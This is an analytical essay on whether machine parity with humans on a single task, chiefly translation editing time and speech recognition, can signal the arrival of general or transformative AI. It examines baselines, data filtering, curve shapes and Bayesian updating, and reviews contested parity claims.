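# Can human parity on one narrow task signal the arrival of general AI?

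## What a forecast from a single task has to assume

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from a single task. The forecaster plots how well machines have done the task over the years, extends the line to the human level, and treats the date it gets there as the arrival date of something much larger, such as AI that can do nearly all human mental work. Such a plot is a parity curve, and there are three main kinds. The first tracks how long professional translators need to correct machine output. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* (2022), from the translation company Translated, projected that this time would fall to one second per word within several years and called that point the singularity. The second, which the evaluation group METR maintains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tracks the length of software task, in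 human working time, that an AI can finish. The third extends scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a set way of marking them) towards a human score or the maximum. If a machine reaches the human level on one such task, does that suggest AI will soon reach that level in general, and if so, how strongly?

The question remains open in late 2026 because AI ability is so uneven. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence", which Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, explains as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models had been tested on tasks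 from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and all had fallen short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best models went within six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A forecaster who had chosen number theory as the test for general AI would now conclude that it had arrived, while one who had chosen the daily work of a research office would conclude that it had not.

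### Human parity, general AI and transformative AI

A machine reaches human parity when its results on a stated test are equal to, or indistinguishable from, those of a stated group of people. A claim of parity is specific to that test and that group. A program may match the average freelancer but do worse than the best one, and a stricter grader may find a gap that a lenient one missed.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Writers use many other definitions, and the choice of definition moves the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every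 task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Narrower definitions give earlier dates. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which leaves out dealing with other people and most whole jobs. By that measure, Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. The model turned a small keyboard into a game console with six working games from a single prompt, but it also built an accurate, joyless course website and did not notice that anything was wrong with it.

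Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the idea in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable" to that revolution would look like. Karnofsky had foreseen some of this difficulty and offered more concrete criteria. One is that AI can do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.

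AI can be transformative without being general, and general without yet being transformative. One of Karnofsky's examples of the first is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress enormously while lacking many other human abilities. The second can happen because new capabilities take time to affect society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and both from when society begins to change measurably. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment, so the lag for electricity is a poor guide to the lag for AI. Still,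 a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Anyone who uses a parity curve to forecast a date has to specify whether the date is for transformative AI or general AI. Human parity at designing experiments might bring transformative AI close while general AI is still a long way off.

### Four links from a test score to a date

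Whatever the target, the inference from one task has the same structure. It needs four things to be true:

1. The machine matches people on the test.
2. The test stands for the task.
3. The task stands for cognitive work in general.
4. The trend holds until the date given.

If the human baseline, meaning the measured performance of the people the machine is compared with, is poor, a claim of parity on the test is unreliable. METR's baseline comes mostly from skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would. METR thinks their times probably overstate what an expert would need in the course of a normal job, so an AI that equals them has matched competent newcomers to the project. An error in the baseline also shifts the forecast date, since the baseline sets the level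 that AI performance has to reach. If performance doubles every year and the true human level is twice what the forecaster assumed, AI reaches it a year later than forecast.

Even if an AI does match people on a test, the test may be a poor stand-in for the task, because test writers want something easy to mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why AI keeps overtaking people on benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over older systems, without regard to human performance. They often include only tasks that are simple to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. METR found that the measured performance of AI agents dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

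A forecast from a single task depends mostly on the step from that task to cognitive work in general, which forecasters defend in two ways. The first is to argue that the task is so demanding that only general ability could do it. Translated argued that language requires an accurate model of reality, more so than any other narrow problem in AI, and that many researchers therefore regard solving translation as the closest thing to producing AGI. If that were true, parity in translation would come close to showing that general AI had arrived. But nobody can tell in advance whether a task has a shortcut, a method that works for it and for little else. Chess turned out to have such a shortcut. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, recalls that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people wrote about how it would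 change the world, but its special-purpose brute force generalised to very little.

The other, more modest defence is that the task need not require general ability, provided that systems which improve at it also improve at most other things. METR's work gives this some support, since it found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. The levels differed, though, and METR expects the length of task that AI can manage to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A forecaster could therefore be right that all abilities are improving together and still be wrong by years about when the slowest will arrive. Even a single model can be uneven across two fields in which developers have invested heavily. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that this OpenAI model set a record on mathematics benchmarks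 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software ones.

Loose wording can hide the step from one task to general intelligence. MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (MT is machine translation) defines the singularity as the point at which AI will equal human intelligence. A few lines later, it uses the word for a "singularity in translation", the point at which top translators take as long to correct a machine's translation as a colleague's. A reader who misses the switch accepts without an argument that translation stands for intelligence in general.

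Finally, the forecast has to assume that the trend will continue. Translated was surprised at how straight its trend line was. It tentatively suggested that each further unit of quality takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and that the industry had kept supplying them in computing power, data and better algorithms. If that is right, the line will stay straight only while the supply keeps growing. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible interruptions. The trend may also continue beyond the range that current tests can measure. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

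Trends break upwards too. Just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, the forecasting site Metaculus projected one for 2035, and as recently as July the projected date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users don't update their old predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

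The forecast needs all four links to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about 41%, even though each step looked fairly safe. The chance that general AI arrives by the forecast date could be higher, because it may arrive for reasons unrelated to the curve.

### Evidence of general AI, and a cause of it

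So far we have considered whether parity on a single task shows how far AI has come. A task can also matter by bringing about general AI. People often confuse the two, as the reaction to the Riemann proof shows.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary", the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. This comparison treats the proof as evidence of danger, not as a cause of it. But in the same comment he treated the proof, or at least the technique, as part of a cause, arguing that the methods behind it should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including the work of making AI better at making AI.

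Marcus looked at the same event and saw little sign of general ability. He noted that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work over months. The work also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing equivalent. His point about guidance is the weaker one, because Alpöge, in an account Mowshowitz reproduces, describes steering the work to the right setting and then watching Claude pull far ahead near the end. His point about checking is stronger, and Yudkowsky partly shares it. Both expect the methods to do best where a machine can verify the answer, but they disagree about how much that covers, especially whether it covers enough of AI research to matter.

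Parity on a narrow task can be evidence that general AI is coming or can help cause it, and these roles require different assumptions. A task is good evidence only if performance on it rises and falls with general ability, though the task itself can be useless. A cause doesn't have to track general ability. An AI that was excellent at improving AI and hopeless at everything else could still hasten general AI, as long as that work was what had been holding progress back. The objection that "it is only one narrow task" is therefore fair when parity is offered as evidence, but not when it is offered as a cause. Whether AI can do such research yet is a separate empirical question, and Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is no.

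### How far one result should move a forecast

For evidence there is an exact rule, which follows from Bayes's theorem in probability theory. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Let "near" mean that general AI arrives within some fixed number of years, N. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(parity | general AI within N years) / P(parity | no general AI within N years)

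The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before learning of parity, and the posterior odds are what they should become afterwards. The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares the probability of parity on the task if general AI is near with the probability of parity if general AI is not near.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that general AI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that parity on the task was likely either way, with a probability of 90% if general AI is near and 60% if it is not. Parity is then 1.5 times as likely if general AI is near, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability becomes 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. Counting imaginary worlds gives the same result. Out of 1,000 worlds, general AI is near in 200, and 180 of those show parity. Of the other 800, 480 also show parity. General AI is therefore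 near in 180 of the 660 worlds where a machine matches people at the task, or about 27%.

Now suppose parity had a 90% chance of occurring if general AI was near and a 10% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability to about 69%. In the thousand worlds, parity now occurs in 180 where general AI is near and in only 80 where it is not.

The 90% is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the chance of parity without general AI, which people tend to leave out. Even if a general AI would certainly translate well, excellent machine translation is weak evidence that general AI is close if there was a good chance of reaching that quality by some narrower route. A shortcut like the one that worked for chess weakens the evidence by raising the chance of parity in worlds where general AI is far away.

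Difficulty alone does not make a task informative either. If parity had a 9% chance with general AI near and a 1% chance otherwise, the ratio would again be 9 and the forecaster would again end at 69%. If both chances were 1%, parity would be very surprising but would leave the forecast unchanged. However surprising the Riemann proof was, it is evidence that general AI is near only to the extent that the proof was more likely with general AI near than without it.

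A steadier parity curve makes the predicted date of crossing the human level more believable, but it can also make the crossing less informative. Under the rule, if the line is so steady that everyone expects the crossing whether or not general AI is close behind, both probabilities are near 100%, their ratio is near 1, and the crossing provides little evidence. Failure to cross would be more informative. With the 90% and 60% from the first example, a forecaster who waited for parity and did not see it should lower their estimate from 20% to about 6%.

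This rule is not enough for a causal claim. Parity on a task that speeds up AI development is a cause of later progress as well as evidence about it, so an estimate has to include the size of the speed-up.

All these inputs, including the 20%, are illustrative. With a ratio of 9, someone who began at 5% would end at about 32%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 90%. Two careful people can therefore agree about what a result means and still disagree about the date. Everything that follows is about how to set these numbers, especially the chance that machines would have matched people at the task anyway.

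## A worked case: translators' editing time

Translated's forecast is convenient to check against the four links because the company explained what it measured, how it cleaned the data and what would count as the human level. The data came from Matecat, a program in which translators correct a machine's suggestion for each sentence. Translated recorded over 2 billion such edits by 136,000 freelance translators and calculated the time to edit, which is the number of seconds a translator spends checking and correcting a passage divided by the number of words in the original. According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the average fell from around 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022.

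Translated used the term "singularity" for an average editing time of 1 second a word, which is how long a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that turns out to need no changes. TNW reported that the average would reach that level in around five years, while Translated's press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* (2022), gave about six. The company's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, made a narrower claim than the headlines. He told TNW that he expected parity within the decade for the top ten languages and for texts of average complexity. He said it had already happened in some domains and a few languages, and might never happen for some rare languages.

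Translated tied its forecast to general AI by arguing that language requires an accurate model of reality. In the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the French word for "it" depends on whether the trophy or the suitcase is meant. Grammar alone does not settle which, so a translator has to know how objects fit into containers. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, an article written for the company's translation product, ModernMT, calls the problem "AI-complete" and a good proxy for general AI. The company's press release went further, saying that many researchers consider solving translation equivalent to producing general AI, and not just the closest thing to it, but neither text names any of these researchers.

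Trombetti also argued, more modestly, that machine translation is a good predictor of what comes next in AI because new methods often appear there early. His best example is the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Its inventors tested it on translation in 2017, and OpenAI's first GPT model followed a year later.

### What the filters removed

Translated averaged only some of the 2 billion edits, which it selected by kind of work. Each of these choices could change the level of the curve, its slope or both.

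The analysis kept six languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. These have plentiful training data, and machine translation already worked well for them. The forecast date therefore applies to the easiest large languages, and a curve for all languages would start at a higher editing time. The effect on the slope is less clear, because systems had more data to learn from in these six languages but also less room to improve.

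The company also dropped every sentence that the translator left unedited, reasoning that these carry no information about editing time. This filter matters most because, as a machine gets better, more of its sentences need no correction, so each year the filter discards a larger share of its best work. Phrase's *98*, an article from another maker of translation software, gives an example of how badly this can mislead. A translator edits three sentences out of five, taking 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After the machine improves, only two need editing, and they take 8 and 10 seconds. The average over edited sentences rises from 8 to 9 seconds, although the average over all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6.

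Phrase counts an untouched sentence as taking no time, which understates the time needed, since somebody still has to read it. But the effect remains when reading time is included. Suppose a sentence needing no edit takes 1 second a word to check and any other sentence takes 3. If the share needing no edit grows from 20% to 60%, the average over all sentences falls from 2.6 seconds a word to 1.8, while the average over edited sentences stays at 3.

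The filter also conflicts with the definition of parity. Translated defined parity as the time it takes to check a translation that needs no changes, but then excluded every translation that needed none. Each translation left in the sample therefore took reading time plus the time to make at least one correction. A quick fix in a long sentence adds little time per word, so the average could still get close to 1 second. But if machine translation became perfect, there would be no sentences left to average. The published trend therefore probably understates how fast machine translation was improving, and a forecaster who waits for the average to reach 1 second may wait too long.

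Translated also excluded edits that took more than 10 seconds a word, treating them as signs of an interruption or of unusual complexity. It was right to remove any that were interruptions, and Phrase similarly discards segments that take longer than 30 seconds. But some must have been sentences where the machine's suggestion was useless and the translator started again. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) gives speeds from another company which imply that a quarter of the jobs translated from scratch ran slower than about 10.9 seconds a word, so 10 seconds is well within the range of ordinary translation.

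How much the filter moves the date depends on whether the slow sentences it removes were becoming rarer. Suppose they made up 10% of the words in 2015, at an average of 15 seconds a word. If their share had halved by 2022, putting them back would raise both ends of the curve, and a straight line would still reach 1 second in about 2028. If their share had stayed at 10%, meaning machines had made no progress on them, the line would reach 1 second in about 2034.

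Other exclusions made the sample harder. Translated left out jobs for large customers, whose customised systems had far shorter editing times than average, and conversions between variants of one language, such as British and American English. It also left out sentences that had a match in a translation memory, a store of earlier human translations. These exclusions raised the curve and made the date later.

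Translators could choose which engine produced their suggestions, and most moved from Google's statistical system to its neural one and then to ModernMT, which Translated introduced in 2018. ModernMT learns from each correction, and it describes the gains as highly dependent on that design and on how efficiently Translated ran its translation work. The curve therefore tracks one company's whole operation, including its AI. Translated did check two other possible causes, changes to Matecat and changes in the quality of the translators' finished work, and judged both negligible. One of its good reasons was that the time translators spent on perfect translations had stayed stable, so they had not simply become faster readers.

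On balance, the filters probably made the forecast conservative for translation of ordinary text in big languages, but they did not do so for hard text or small languages.

### Three curves through the same two points

Anyone can recompute the date from the two published endpoints, 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022, but the result depends on the shape of the curve between and beyond them. The table shows three shapes, where t is years since 2015.

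| Shape | Formula (seconds a word) | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.5 − 0.214t | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.00 | 1.14 | about 2027 |
| Constant percentage fall | 3.5 × 0.923^t | 2.98 | 2.54 | 2.00 | 1.45 | about 2031 |
| Approach to a floor of 1 second | 1 + 2.5 × 0.877^t | 2.92 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.59 | never; 1.1 seconds about 2040 |

On the straight line, editing time falls by the same 0.21 seconds every year. With a constant percentage fall, it drops by 7.7% of whatever time is left, so the yearly gain shrinks. The third curve treats 1 second as the time needed just to read the text. Only the time above that second can shrink, and it falls by about 12% a year, from 2.5 seconds in 2015 to 1 second in 2022. It would still be 0.1 seconds in about 2040.

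Between 2015 and 2022 the three curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart. The one intermediate value in the press does not help to choose between them. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* put the 2017 average at around 3 seconds, which fits all three. (It also gave the yearly fall as a little more than a tenth of a second. By its own figures the fall was about a fifth, and at a tenth the curve would not reach 1 second until the early 2030s, well after the 2027 or 2028 that it reported.)

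Translated used far more than two data points when it found that its trend was so straight. With billions of edits, random error in the yearly averages would be tiny, so the straightness deserves some weight. But a gap of 0.17 seconds is small compared with the effect one would expect from changes in the mix of texts, engines and translators over seven years.

The straight line also can't continue for long. It reaches zero in 2031, when translators would be correcting text without taking any time to read it, so it must flatten before then, either above 1 second or at it. According to TNW, Trombetti's team had expected progress to slow near the human level and was surprised that it hadn't yet. But the average was still 2 seconds, a full second above that level.

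The choice of curve moves the date by more than a decade, but the announcement contains no discussion of it. A reader with no strong view about the curve's shape should therefore treat the forecast as a range from 2027 to some time after 2040.

### What the average hides

Terribile's study shows how much variation a single figure for editing speed can leave out. It covers 90 million words that 879 linguists translated for the company TranslateMedia between January 2019 and June 2021, in 11 language pairs. They translated about 66 million words themselves and post-edited the other 24 million, meaning they corrected a machine's draft.

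Post-editing was 66% faster on average. It was 130% faster from English to French but 7% slower from English to Swedish, even though linguists had post-edited over a million words in that pair. From English to Polish, it was 18% faster on average, but a small group of extremely fast jobs accounted for the whole gain. One of these was recorded at 9,721 words an hour, which Terribile judged to be a measurement error because it is close to the limit of how fast anyone could read both texts. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editing was 4% slower than translating from scratch.

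Speed varied more between post-editing jobs than between ordinary translation jobs when measured in words per hour, but less when measured in hours per thousand words. This can happen because the second unit gives slow work more weight. If one job runs at 500 words an hour and another of the same length at 2,000, the average speed is 1,250 words an hour, or 2.9 seconds a word, but the average time is 4.5 seconds a word. Translated used time per word, which is the right choice for predicting how long a text of a given length will take, but it gives slow work more weight and the 10-second cut-off more influence than an average of speeds would.

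None of this makes Translated's averages wrong. A huge sample removes random variation between translators and texts, but not the effect of a steady change in what the sample contains. If two language pairs differ by 2 seconds a word, moving about 8% of all the words from the slower pair to the faster one lowers the average by 0.16 seconds, which is nearly the whole gap between the straight line and the curve with a floor. The average would also fall if customers sent in more routine product descriptions and fewer novels each year.

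The study also casts doubt on 1 second as the human level. The company's article compares the machine with a colleague's translation that needs no editing, but the press release compares it with what colleagues actually produce, which includes mistakes. At TranslateMedia a second linguist revised every human translation, and the middle half of these jobs took between 0.9 and 3.0 seconds a word. Translated's 2022 average of 2 seconds is within that range, but this does not show that machines had reached parity, because the two companies measured different work. Comparing jobs within TranslateMedia is fairer, and there the middle half of post-editing jobs took 2.5 to 6.8 seconds a word, so correcting machine translations still took much longer than revising human ones. However, an error of half a second in the human level would shift the straight-line date by more than two years.

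Terribile supports Translated on one point, that time, despite its faults, is a better measure than edit distance of the effort of correcting a text. Edit distance is the number of characters a translator changes. Many companies judge machine translation by it, and some use it to set pay. But in this study it correlated only moderately with speed, so it can't stand in for effort.

### Time to edit since 2022

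A 2026 figure from Translated would largely settle which curve was right, since the straight line gives 1.1 seconds for this year and the curve with a floor gives 1.6. The company appears not to have published one. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, which was still on its website in September 2026, claims a linear decline "for over a decade" and a rapid approach to singularity, but gives no value. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), the launch announcement for the latest version of the company's translation system, does not mention time to edit.

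Translated's silence is weak evidence that editing time is no longer falling at the same rate, since a company with an average of 1.1 seconds would have good reason to advertise it. The silence may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that Lara's buyers want to know how it compares with rival products, and a ten-year record of one company's editing times doesn't show that. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) still lists editing time among the things customers should track. For its own headline result, however, the company now uses an approval rate, the share of sentences that at least two of three professional reviewers judge good enough for professional use.

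Translated also counts errors per thousand words, because editing time can fall when editors overlook mistakes. The company warns of a "fluency trap", in which drafts from large language models read so well that an editor may miss a serious mistake and finish sooner, leaving a worse translation. In 2022, machine output had about 50 errors per thousand words. A top translator's review cut that to about 10, and a second review cut it to 5. The error rates after review had not changed much over the years, so the company could argue that its translators were not saving time by being careless.

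Another advantage of an error count is that it can be applied to people. For *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, Translated had translators work on chats, customer reviews and product descriptions without machine help. Other professionals then marked the errors in these translations and in Lara's without knowing which were which. The paper's chart plots "language singularity" against the error rates of the median translator and of the top 1%. This is a more direct comparison than editing time, though it raises the usual problems of testing a machine against people.

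But it does not continue the old series. Startupbusiness' *Meet Lara, Translated's artificial intelligence for translations* gives 11 errors per thousand words for machine translation in the year before Lara, and Translated's *The Power of Languages* gives 2.4 for Lara. A fall from 50 to 11 in a year or two would be far steeper than any fall in the editing times, so a change in the texts or in what counted as an error is a more likely explanation.

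How close the machine seems to have come also depends on which of the newer measures is used. A rate of 2.4 errors per thousand words makes the system look nearly finished, since only about one 20-word sentence in twenty would contain an error. But in the company's approval test of the same generation of Lara, reviewers found only 65% of its sentences up to a professional standard. The texts were different, with business content in one test and chats and reviews in the other, and a reviewer can reject a sentence that contains no outright error.

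Translated's *The Future of AI Translation* now defines the singularity differently, as the point at which nobody can tell the machine's translations from those of a top human translator. A system could meet that standard even if its translations still took more than 1 second a word to check. Checking time could also fall to 1 second a word because editors had become too trusting.

### The translation trend and the step to general AI

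The forecast has held up reasonably well for translation, as far as anyone outside the company can tell. Machine translation has continued to improve, and the company now tells buyers that leading systems have broadly reached the quality that businesses need. The straight-line date has not quite arrived. The data supported a claim that editing times in major languages would come close to the time needed for checking sometime between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but the company announced only the early end of that range.

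The inference from parity in translation to general AI is much weaker, as developments since 2022 show. Translated reports that on a public benchmark in July 2026, blind reviewers rated Lara, a system built for translation, slightly above the general-purpose models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lara was also 23 times as fast as Fable 5, at about a quarter of the cost. The general models' closeness to a specialist supports Trombetti's modest argument, since it suggests that skill in translation rises along with other abilities. But Lara's higher rating means that a system can translate at least as well as the best general models without being one. Since a specialized system could reach parity in translation, parity should move a forecast of general AI only a little.

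The company's own statements support this. Its article announcing the approach of singularity also said that machines "won't ever replace humans". By the end of 2025, Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025) presented translation as a field that exposes structural limits in current AI. PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* had been less restrained than the company, saying that the technological singularity would likely follow once the machine matched a human translator.

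Trombetti's remark that parity had already arrived in some domains and languages by January 2023 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that parity signals general AI, which had plainly not arrived by then. A defender of the claim can answer that only parity on the most difficult texts, where a translator has to understand the world, would signal general AI. That position is reasonable, but Translated's curve can't support it, because the company drew the curve from six well-resourced languages after removing the sentences that took translators longest.

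## Checking that parity was reached

Before considering what a claim of human parity implies about general AI, we need to check that the machine matched people at the task. Machine translation is a good example because developers published the outputs behind the best-known claims, and other researchers tested them again.

### Microsoft's claim of 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals do. By their definition, a machine has reached parity if there is no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for its translations and their scores for human translations of the same text.

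The test used 2,001 sentences from the 2017 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning, without knowing who or what had produced it. The best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5.

Microsoft's team was careful. It planted damaged translations to catch inattentive raters, repeated the ratings, released the data and limited its claim to Chinese–English news. It also compared the machine with three human translations. One by translators told to work from scratch scored 68.5, one by people correcting Google's output scored 67.3, and the competition's official reference, the human translation used as its standard, scored only 62.1. If Microsoft had used only that reference, it could have announced that its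 machine was far better than people.

### Why a tie does not show equality

A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if there were no real difference. An unsurprising result can mean that the human and machine translations are equally good, or that the testers collected too few ratings to tell. Suppose raters truly prefer the human translation 55% of the time when they have a preference. A standard test on 200 such judgements will miss that preference about three times in four, while a test on 1,000 will detect it almost nine times in ten. Parity is therefore easier to reach under Microsoft's definition when the test is smaller.

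Microsoft's scores illustrate the problem. The main result pooled at least 1,827 ratings per system, all on one sample of sentences, and a gap of 0.07 standard deviations was enough to place the machines significantly above the corrected Google output. The team also tried three other samples, with just over 600 ratings per system in each. In all three, the human translation made from scratch scored above every machine, by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations, but none of these gaps was significant. A gap of 0.10 therefore counted as parity in a small sample, although a gap of 0.07 had counted as a real difference in the large one.

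To show equality, testers have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that margin. If they would accept a preference for the human translation of between 48% and 52%, they need about 2,400 judgements, not counting ties, even if the result is exactly 50%.

### Whole articles and original texts

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used a different test to compare Microsoft's machine translations with the best human ones. They hired professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years of experience, to pick the better of two translations. The translators judged some texts as single sentences in random order and others as whole articles.

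On single sentences, the professional judges preferred the machine for accuracy 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that was not significant. On whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%, a significant difference. If the judgements were independent, a shift this large between the two conditions would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Since professionals judged both, expertise alone did not reveal the gap in accuracy.

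Some translation errors are obvious only when raters read the whole article. In one news story, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine, which translated each sentence separately, gave it three different names. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. Raters who judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the Chinese, preferred the human translation even when they read one sentence at a time.

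A second problem was that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had five people rank translations of 503 sentences, with the neighbouring sentences visible. The human translation ranked clearly higher on text first written in Chinese, while the machine translation ranked slightly, but not significantly, higher on text first written in English.

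They then split Microsoft's own ratings in the same way, and the human translation was rated significantly better on the originally Chinese sentences. This result can't easily be explained by a stricter test, because the ratings came from the same crowd workers, using the same sliders on the same isolated sentences. Combining these sentences with the easier half of the text had hidden the difference.

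These two changes bring the test closer to the actual task, though a defender of the 2018 claim might complain that critics kept changing the test until people won. People read news as whole articles, and someone who needs a Chinese text in English rarely has one that was first written in English.

### Who judges, and whom the machine has to match

Requiring expert judges is more debatable. Two of the five raters in the study by Toral and colleagues were professional translators, and the other three were bilingual researchers in language technology. The gap between human and machine was almost three times as large in the professionals' rankings as in the researchers'. The professionals also agreed with each other slightly more, scoring 0.25 against the researchers' 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few raters, individual taste could explain part of these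 differences.

The quality of the human translation matters as much. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) adds a second human translation of the Chinese articles, which a different agency produced and edited heavily for fluency. One bilingual author checked 150 sentences without knowing the source of each translation, and found at least one error in 81 sentences of the first human translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine's. The second human translation left out words more often than the machine's did. Professionals who judged whole articles for accuracy had no significant preference between those two translations.

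Error counts also depend on who counts them. In that study, 79% of the machine's sentences contained an error. Microsoft's team had used nearly the same categories on output from the same system, and by its figures the share was at most 26%. The samples differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A machine's error rate therefore means little unless the same person has also counted the errors in a human translation.

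Both problems recurred in the next round of claims. The 2019 competition ended with a claim that a Facebook system translated better than people from English to German, and as well as people from English to Russian and from German to English. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-tested all three on about 300 sentences each, with the surrounding text available. The table gives the share of judgements, excluding ties, that favoured the human translation. An asterisk marks a significant difference from 50%.

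| Direction | Professional translators | Other bilingual raters |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 51% | 46% |
| English to Russian | 55%* | 56%* |
| German to English, official reference | 48% | 27%* |
| German to English, second human translation | 60%* | 22%* |

Only the English–German claim held up, and only as parity. From German to English, the professionals rated the machine level with one human translator and below a second, so the result depended on which translator's work the organisers had chosen. The 2019 raters had scored the second translator's work against the official reference, which was worded more like the machine's output. Toral concluded that this had probably counted against the second translator. Only one rater in this direction was not a translator, and that person strongly preferred the machine to both humans.

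Even the English–German tie is only weak evidence of parity. With 432 untied judgements from professionals, the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 56%. That range includes the 55% that was enough to refute the parity claim for Russian, where there were twice as many judgements.

Toral left open whether a machine should have to match an average professional or a champion, as Deep Blue did in chess, and whether a difference that experts can see matters if most users can't. The answers depend on the purpose of the forecast. A company deciding whether to buy translations needs to know what its readers notice. Testing a claim that machines do the work as well as the people who do it for a living requires competent professionals as the human baseline and judges who can recognise mistakes.

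### The moving human error rate in speech recognition

The human baseline also moved in speech transcription, which looks easier to audit because the score is a count of wrong words. The standard test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, for which researchers had long quoted a human error rate of about 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft remeasured that rate in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong, and Microsoft's system got 5.8% wrong. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the error rates were 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for the system.

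A few months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM published *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They had several people transcribe the same recordings and another person check the work, then took the best result as the human level. This was an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By that measure, Microsoft's 2016 system made about 14% more errors than people on Switchboard and over 60% more on CallHome.

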